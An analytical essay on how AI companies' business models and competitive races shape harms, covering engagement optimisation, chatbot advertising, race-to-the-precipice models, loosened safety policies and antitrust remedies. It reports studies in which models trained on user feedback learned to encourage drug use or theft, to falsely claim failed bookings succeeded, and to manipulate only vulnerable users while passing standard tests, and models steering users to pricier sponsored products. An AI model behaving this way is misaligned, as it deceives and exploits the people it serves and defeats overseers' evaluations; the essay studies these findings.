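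The company behind Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, wanted to keep users talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a model to predict whether a user would reply to a given message. The chatbot then drafted several messages and sent the one that the model rated most likely to get a reply. In live tests this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. The researchers did not measure whether users were better off. Longer conversations could comfort a lonely person or be a sign of dependence, and the company would earn the same in either case.

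Average figures can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user would reward it for doing so. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had gone through. In one experiment where only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

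The main doubt about this study is whether it is realistic. Other language models played the users, and the researchers described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent, which may have made them easy to spot. Still, OpenAI's tests before the April update also looked good on average, and real users reveal a lot about themselves to chatbots.

A model can also learn to please customers on behalf of a business. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. They told the models to stay truthful. Another model checked the texts for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. These were more common after the training than before it in 18 of 20 comparisons.

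The increases are less dramatic than they sound in the paper's summary. The largest, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, means that false content went from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became more accurate. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. One version of Qwen misdescribed products more often after training but sold hardly any more of them. Still, the results show fairly consistently that models rewarded for persuading people tend to become somewhat less truthful. That matters more for frontier companies now that one of them earns money when its users buy things.

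### Advertising in chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, an $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would not optimise for time spent. It also ruled out showing ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as mental health. OpenAI's ad policy lists grief, loneliness and relationship distress among the sensitive contexts.

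OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. But with more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI earns less than a dollar per user per year from ads at that rate, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI has a much stronger motive to turn free users into subscribers than to show them more ads. That could change as ads reach more people and each ad earns more.

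How advertisers pay affects which harm to expect. OpenAI lets them pay for views or clicks, or aim for an outcome such as a purchase, and by August most campaigns used clicks or outcomes. An advertiser who pays per click does not care how long the conversation lasted, so the attention example fits ChatGPT less well than a social media feed that sells views. When advertisers want clicks and purchases, the more likely harm is that people buy the wrong thing.

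Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington gave 23 chatbot models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor, then had them recommend a flight. The marketing firm Goodie reports that 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about 50 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. In another test, GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94 per cent of the time, according to the abstract in Library Journal infoDOCKET's *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026).

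The experiment shows that a company could easily turn its chatbot against its users by giving it an instruction, and the wide gap between Grok and Claude suggests that training can make a model somewhat resistant. But the researchers wrote the instruction these models followed, so the experiment is not evidence that any company gives one like it. OpenAI uses one system to pick ads and another to write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

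Sceptics doubt that this separation will last. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough but noted that Google and Facebook had started the same way. He added that OpenAI had reserved the right to introduce new formats and ways of buying ads. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. This technically keeps the promise, since ChatGPT's own answers stay separate, but users who click the ad leave a chatbot that advises them for one that is trying to sell them something.

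*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the more basic worry that a company might train the model itself to bring in advertising revenue, which users would find much harder to detect than a labelled ad. Mixing ads into answers can also worsen a chatbot's performance. In the experiments in *Ads That Talk Back*, chatbots that served ads did 2 to 3 per cent worse on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks.

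### Which harms depend on the revenue model

Present harms differ a great deal in how much they owe to the way a company earns money.

| Present harm | Does the revenue model plausibly cause it? |
|---|---|
| Flattery and overuse | In part. Return visits help both advertising and subscription businesses, but a careless non-profit could make the same mistake. |
| Steering people to worse purchases | Yes, if sponsors can influence the answers. |
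| Collecting intimate data | In part. Personalised ads give a company a reason to use past chats, but so do features such as memory. |
| Biased decisions about jobs or loans | Seldom. The bias usually comes from the data, though a seller may have little reason to look for it. |
| Surveillance or false accusations by governments | Seldom. The state decides on the use, though a company may profit by supplying the tool. |

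Bias and misuse by governments are the clearest examples of harms that the argument does not explain. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) attributes discrimination by AI mainly to the data, as in the earlier example of the hiring tool. He also notes that some authoritarian governments rely on companies' tools for surveillance and for suppressing dissent. A company funded by subscriptions could sell them the same tools. The Dutch tax administration's wrongful fraud accusations did not depend on advertising or subscriptions either.

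Even a slant that helps sellers need not come from the revenue model. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the products sound better, though no advertiser had paid for that. Before attributing a chatbot's overly favourable description of a sponsor's product to the sponsorship, it would therefore make sense to check whether the chatbot describes other products just as favourably.

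Dependence on chatbots and the loss of skills are harder to attribute to how companies earn money. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that companies have no apparent economic incentive to encourage people to use their products less. They searched the documentation of seven model families and found that developers gave these harms far less attention than hate speech or cybersecurity. But academics also neglected them, and most academics are not paid by advertisers. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard blame this partly on the industry's influence over research and partly on the difficulty of measuring slow psychological harm. Such harm would be difficult to measure under any business model.

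### A new business model, or liability for harm

The alternative to changing how a company earns money is to make it pay for the damage. Product liability does this by letting people claim compensation for injuries from a defective product. In the earlier example, a user who spends more than two hours a day with the chatbot loses (*t* − 2)² dollars compared with the best outcome. If the advertising company had to compensate users for the whole loss, it would do best at two and a half hours, where the loss is 25 cents. If it had to pay for half the loss, it would choose three hours. If it had to pay for a quarter, it would choose four hours, the same as with no liability.

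Liability works well when victims can prove what happened to them, and poorly when the harm is slight, slow or spread over millions of people. The lawsuits so far concern the most severe harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that her product liability claims could go ahead where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

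Both families are suing over the design of a product, and neither has to prove that a particular source of revenue led to that design. Liability therefore covers more than a ban on advertising, which would not have affected ChatGPT in 2025. But compensation comes after the injury, and someone who has only lost sleep or overpaid for a flight is unlikely to sue.

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It might, for instance, make them test models for sycophancy before release, which OpenAI promised to do after its April update. But a company can pass the tests and still do harm. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety training sometimes improved a model's test scores but left much of its manipulative behaviour in place.

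Changing the business model also has drawbacks. OpenAI says that ads help pay for the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, and users who dislike them can buy a more expensive subscription or accept fewer free messages. If a law banned the ads, some people who cannot afford a subscription might lose part of a useful service. Making OpenAI's own promise binding would have fewer drawbacks, since a company could still sell ads but could not let them influence answers or training.

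Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it carries ads, but to find out whether advertising has influenced a model's training, a regulator would need to see the reward signals and internal test results. OpenAI disclosed even the outline of these in 2025 only after users had noticed that something was wrong. If governments cannot get that access, a ban on advertising in chatbots becomes easier to defend, at least as a remedy for steered purchases. But the ban would leave subscription companies free to train on whatever keeps people subscribed.

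## How competition between AI companies affects safety

No company earns money from human extinction, so the pursuit of revenue explains existential risk less well than it explains AI that flatters users or steers their purchases. People who trace existential risk to the companies usually blame competition instead. Safety tests take time, and safety research uses chips that could otherwise train a company's next model. A careful company may therefore lose to a less careful one. If every company fears this, they may all take less care than any of them would without competitors.

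On this view, the problem comes from the number of competitors and what each stands to gain by winning, so replacing a reckless executive with a cautious one would change little. This is the main argument that existential risk calls for structural change. It is awkward for many critics of large technology companies because it can support having fewer, larger companies.

### A model of the race

The best-known version is a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities matter:

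- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

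Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

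*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as teams are more numerous or more hostile. A team bears the extra risk only in the cases where it wins, and with many rivals those cases are rare.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas.

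| μ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The last two rows show an exception. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take safety risks and the winner out of five is seldom weak.

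Teams are safest in every case when they have no information, because a team with information can tell when a risk is worth taking. This result is fragile because the teams choose their level of safety once and never react to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a company that cannot see whether its rival has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. This seems closer to the real industry, where rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a lag, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes.

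### A smaller game

In a simple example, two equally able companies compete for a prize of 10. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 5. A company that rushes always beats a careful one, but has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which it loses 10 instead of gaining the prize. If only one company rushes, its expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and its careful rival gets nothing. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, so its expected payoff is half of 6, or 3.

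Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If the other is careful, rushing brings 6 instead of 5, and if the other rushes, it brings 3 instead of 0. So both rush and get 3 each, although both could have had 5 by being careful. A single company with the same technology would be careful, because that would bring it 10 and rushing only 6. The incentive to rush is stronger with three companies. Each can expect 3.33 if all are careful, so a company that rushes alone gains an extra 2.67, compared with 1 when there are two companies.

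A merger is not the only way out, however. The table shows what one of two companies can expect if a disaster costs more.

| Cost of a disaster | Both careful | It rushes, rival careful | It is careful, rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, to the company that causes it | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 50, to the company that causes it | 5 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 50, to both companies | 5 | −2 | −10 | −6 |

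If a court could make the company that caused a disaster pay 50, each company would do better by taking care, whatever its rival did. The number of companies, their owners and their business models could all stay the same. In this version of the game, the argument for structural change fails because liability is less drastic and works as well.

Extinction is more like the last row, because it would harm careful and careless companies alike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assume this. A company that trusts its rival to be careful should still be careful. But if it expects the rival to rush, it loses 10 by being careful and only 6 by rushing too. Companies may therefore race despite fearing a shared disaster, even when fear of a large fine would have stopped them.

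Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three teach, that a catastrophe would also hit companies that had dropped out, so "they may as well participate". This result goes further than *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which describes companies cutting safety until winning is barely worthwhile. It might explain why some executives warn about extinction while spending billions on development, and why they ask for rules that would bind their rivals too.

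### What the game leaves out

Companies may be unable to pay for the damage they do. If a company has only 12 to lose, a penalty of 50 has the same effect as a penalty of 12. Rushing alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, which is still better than 5. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers set up a mutual (an insurance company owned by its policyholders) and police each other through it. A mutual could pay larger claims than one company could, and its members would have a reason to watch for carelessness. It would help with a large accident but not with extinction, after which nobody could collect anything.

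The game also leaves out what a monopolist would do with its position. It counts the whole prize of 10 as a benefit, even if some of it comes from overcharging customers. A monopolist has good reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it, but less reason than a company with rivals to fix a biased hiring tool, because its customers cannot go elsewhere. If powerful AI is as important as the model assumes, sole control of it would itself be dangerous.

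Foreign rivals limit how much a merger can reduce the incentive to rush. If two of three companies are American and they merge, their gain from rushing alone falls from 2.67 to 1, but the merged company still rushes because it faces the foreign one. A national merger would remove that incentive only if the foreign company were far behind or had agreed to limits of its own.

Customers could reduce the pressure to rush by avoiding careless companies. If enough of them did, rushing would no longer guarantee a win. Suppose a rushing company beat a careful one only six times in ten. A company that rushed against a careful rival could expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and a careful company facing a rushing rival could expect 4. Care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar effect, in which teams that skip precautions may be found out and lose their market.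 A careless team that is 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival takes 60 per cent of the market, but a one-in-six chance of being found out cuts its expected share to 50 per cent.

### Fewer companies, or one rule for all of them

If more companies make the race more dangerous, breaking up the largest ones could increase existential risk. Someone who fears extinction might reasonably support mergers that a critic of monopoly would oppose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, and that consolidation can reduce the danger. They also find that giving each company more resources reduces the danger when there are few companies and increases it when there are many. A cautious public developer might make private ones more careful, although it would add a competitor.

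Gan, an economist, has tried to quantify the race between AI companies. His model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
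|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule binds three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The absolute figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability. He then calculated how strong the rivalry would have to be for them to choose that. When he started from 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduced the probability to about 4 per cent. If full speed carries a risk below about 12 per cent, no level of rivalry in the model leads companies to spend half of their computing power on capability.

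The more useful result is that competition makes companies much less willing to wait. Under a common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, a threshold that reflects only the cost of receiving profits a month later. A company racing against two others requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each company considers only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning.

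With only one company, both of these extra terms disappear and the threshold falls to 0.25, the same as with the common rule. So a monopoly and a rule that binds every company lead to the same pace in this model, and only the monopoly requires structural change. The choice between them then depends on whether a government could enforce the rule, and on how much harm the monopolist would do in other ways. (If the companies agreed on the rule among themselves, antitrust law might stand in the way.)

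Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's main case, if one of the three companies slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they devote to capabilities only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a convincing commitment from one company would lead others to slow down. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize, and that if the prize is small enough, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

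Structure could also affect safety by changing what companies gain from winning. Gan calculates that three separate companies would face a 12 per cent risk if speed had no effect on who won the prize. In the smaller game, if the winner had to give the loser half of the prize, rushing alone would be worth only 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and each company would do better by taking care, whatever its rival did. Companies could do something like this by owning shares in each other, which would lower the enmity in Armstrong's model without a merger. But companies that share profits also have less reason to compete on price.

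If every company published all its capability findings immediately, the effect would be similar. No company could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical change in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that competition, profit and speed all conflict with safety, and that societies should stop pursuing endless economic growth and treat AI as a commons. The race models only partly support this proposal. A commons would help if it made people care less about who won, but the teams in Armstrong's model are not necessarily seeking profit, and two governments or two charities that each badly wanted to be first would cut corners in the same way.

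### How safety promises have changed

Changes to companies' safety policies offer some evidence that real companies behave like those in the models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time.

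Anthropic's policy changed more. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the policy always included an exception. At first this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Semafor quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

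The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused and the others did not. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate the work of top research teams, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

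Both promises fit the models well. A team with a long lead can put more effort into safety, as in Armstrong's case where capabilities are public, and a company that trusts its rivals should be careful, as in the last row of the smaller game. In the models, the danger is greatest when rivals are close behind and careless. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

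But competition is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the company loosened its promise because of a race it only expected to lose. Williams and Freund report two further reasons. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger expensive measures. And Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks that the strictest security standards are not yet achievable, which would be just as true if Anthropic had no competitors. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

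Changes in safety testing time are hard to interpret. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI could have been rushing, but it had also automated some of its tests, which could explain the shorter reviews. We would need to know what these reviews missed to judge whether the change made models less safe.

Outside ratings suggest that the loosening goes beyond two companies. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) described a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Reviewers can establish that a promise has become weaker, but it is much harder to establish why, because every frontier company has rivals and there is no monopolist to compare them with.

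Companies have also accepted delays and extra computing that a simple race model would not predict. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. At the end of November Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. It also began a trial in which it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Six weeks is short compared with the delays in Gan's model, but a company would not accept it if it thought any delay would make it lose the race.

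### When competition makes AI safer

Companies can also compete on safety. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic was the first to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their laws. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, which Williams and Freund welcome as support for a "race to the top". This is evidence that companies copy each other's safety policies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that the safety measures companies share are effective in the long term.

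The economic case is strongest for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several businesses that buy access to the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation, so an agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result does not contradict Armstrong's.

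Competition can slow AI releases as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage. But a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes, so whether rivalry speeds up deployment depends partly on the size of the advantage of being first. Armstrong's model leaves out this reason to wait, because the race ends as soon as one team builds its AI.

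Customers can reward safety only if they know which products are safe. The Civitas Institute argues that safety is becoming easier to judge as researchers publish more about how models behave and as laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to disclose safety information. If so, conduct regulation could make competition safer without structural change to the companies.

Customers may not reward a company for reducing the risk of extinction, even if they understand that risk. InfoQ describes mostly hostile replies to Anthropic's delay, including one from a user who hoped that Google would crush the company. Angry comments are a poor guide to what most customers think, but individual customers do have little incentive to choose a safer model for this reason. A travel agency that pays more for a reliable chatbot keeps most of the benefit, whereas someone who accepts a slower or more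 expensive model to reduce the risk of extinction shares the benefit with everyone alive, including the customers of the company that rushed.

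## Market concentration and the case for breaking companies up

Many critics of the technology industry think a company without rivals is dangerous, even if it has no need to race, because nobody can refuse its terms. They want more companies, each with less power, and some want governments to break up the largest ones.

### AI Now's argument

"There is no AI without Big Tech", the AI Now Institute wrote in 2023, by which it meant mainly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Its reports of 2023 and 2025 make an argument with four premises:

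1. A few companies control the computing power, data and distribution that AI products need.
2. This control lets them set terms for users, workers and governments.
3. Those terms cause or sustain much of the harm that AI does.
4. A rule about one product leaves the control in place, so the company can do similar harm with its next product.

If all four are true, policy has to reduce the companies' power as well as regulate what they sell.

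The 2023 report supports the first premise by calling AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rent its servers and compete to be bought by it. The 2025 report puts more weight on distribution. For example, Google can place its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that companies already buy. Some researchers outside the campaign against Big Tech see the same pattern. Jack Corrigan of CSET, a national security and technology think tank, says in The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that the largest companies directly or indirectly control many of the inputs to AI development.

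The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In 2023 Microsoft threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers who were building rival AI tools, which is a clear use of control over an input. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) adds an example about governments. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax for up to fifty years, which could cost the state more than $1.7 billion in tax on electricity alone at one large site. The examples about workers are weaker. AI Now argues that AI tools lead to closer monitoring of workers, but employers set the terms of that monitoring and could buy similar software from a small company.

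AI Now supports the fourth premise with the example of a facial recognition law in Washington state. Campaigners wanted to ban police use, but the state, with Microsoft's support, required audits and consultation instead. AI Now concludes that audits can displace stronger measures. It wants companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it, as makers of medicines do, and it wants some uses banned, such as inferring employees' emotions.

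Most of these demands would regulate companies' conduct. The structural demands are tighter control of mergers and, in the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, "breaking up big companies". The two kinds of demand can work against each other, because a company with a large legal department can afford to prove that its products are safe and a start-up may not be able to.

### How concentrated the industry is

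Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI data-centre chips at 80 per cent or more, so that market's concentration score is at least 6,400. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. These shares contribute 1,410 points, and the other companies add at most about 150 if none has more than 4 per cent. By this measure the chip market is far more concentrated than the cloud market, although AI Now and others aim most of their proposals at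 the cloud companies.

However, the cloud figures cover every kind of computing, including ordinary websites. Few companies can supply the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, so a market limited to that service would probably have a higher concentration score. Smaller companies may also find it hard to catch up. According to AI Now, the largest technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and infrastructure in 2024, and four of them expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025.

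Models used to come from universities as well as companies, but Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Yet of the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Google was a giant before the current boom. AI Now wrote in 2025 that profitable uses of AI were not even on the horizon. OpenAI still loses money, but Fortune reported in December 2026 that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year.

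Competition from Chinese companies is the other main counter-evidence. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, reportedly at a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day. DeepSeek's model was open-weight, so anyone could download, run and modify it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can therefore switch to a somewhat weaker model and pay only for the computing.

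AI Now replies that cheaper models help the cloud companies, because people use more of what becomes cheap. If the cost of an answer fell by 90 per cent and people asked for more than ten times as many, they would spend more on computing. AI Now also argues that the cloud companies gain if computing stays scarce, since they own it. Both claims could be true, but together they mean that no change in the cost of AI could count against the argument.

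A more informative test is whether developers can leave their cloud provider. According to AI Now, by mid-2025 OpenAI had escaped an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, but it still owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue and sold software developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud. According to a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and changed its role from OpenAI's exclusive partner to its primary one. OpenAI now has more freedom than AI Now's first premise suggests, although only a few companies are large enough to replace Microsoft. A small start-up would have much less bargaining power than OpenAI did.

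### Four antitrust remedies

*AI and Market Concentration*, by Von Thun, Radsch and Nie of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, proposes most of the main remedies: blocking harmful mergers and partnerships, forcing monopolists to sell businesses, making AI models work with one another and regulating cloud computing as a public utility. AI Now would also separate the cloud business from the model business.

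| Remedy | Example | Structural change? |
|---|---|---|
| Divestiture | Google sells its Chrome browser, through which it can promote Gemini. | Yes |
| Separating cloud from models | Google, Microsoft and Amazon each choose between renting out computing power and building models. | Yes |
| Interoperability | OpenAI lets users take their chat history to a rival, and businesses can replace one model with another without rewriting their software. | No |
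| Cloud as a public utility | Amazon rents chips to Anthropic's rivals on the same terms as to Anthropic. | No |

Interoperability and utility rules are conduct regulation, even though antitrust campaigners often list them with break-ups.

Whether separation does more than a utility rule depends on what profits the cloud company would protect by refusing to serve rivals. Suppose it costs a cloud monopolist $4 a month to supply the computing for one chatbot user. Its own chatbot sells for $10, and a start-up that depends on its computing has a better chatbot that would sell for $12. If the cloud company refuses to serve the start-up, it earns $6 per user. If it agrees, it can charge up to $12 for the computing and earn $8, so it gains by serving the start-up. It would charge the same $12 if a court had made it give up its own chatbot, so separation would do nothing for users here. A utility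 rule that capped the price of computing at $5 would help, because several start-ups could then compete and bring the price of a chatbot down towards $5.

Now suppose that people who use the start-up's chatbot search the web less, which costs the cloud company $3 per user in advertising. Serving the start-up is then worth only $5, so the company earns more by refusing and selling its own chatbot for a profit of $6. After separation, it would have no chatbot to sell, so it would serve the start-up and earn the $5. Separation is therefore most useful when a cloud company sees AI as a threat to another of its businesses. That is plausible for Google because of its search advertising, but less so where several cloud companies compete to serve the start-up.

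Separation would also change how AI research is paid for. Google's advertising profits now fund its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would have to find its own revenue, which might make it less careful to avoid flattering users or giving sponsored answers. A utility rule avoids this problem but needs a regulator to supervise it, because a cloud company could charge every developer the same price and still give its favourite the newest chips first.

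### What courts and agencies have decided

In June 2025 AI Now was hopeful about the courts. The US Justice Department had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology, and was asking for break-ups that AI Now described as "all but inconceivable a few years ago". Judges have since refused both requests.

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal restraints on competition, and that generative AI had begun to compete seriously with Google's search engine. He instead barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Google could still pay companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default.

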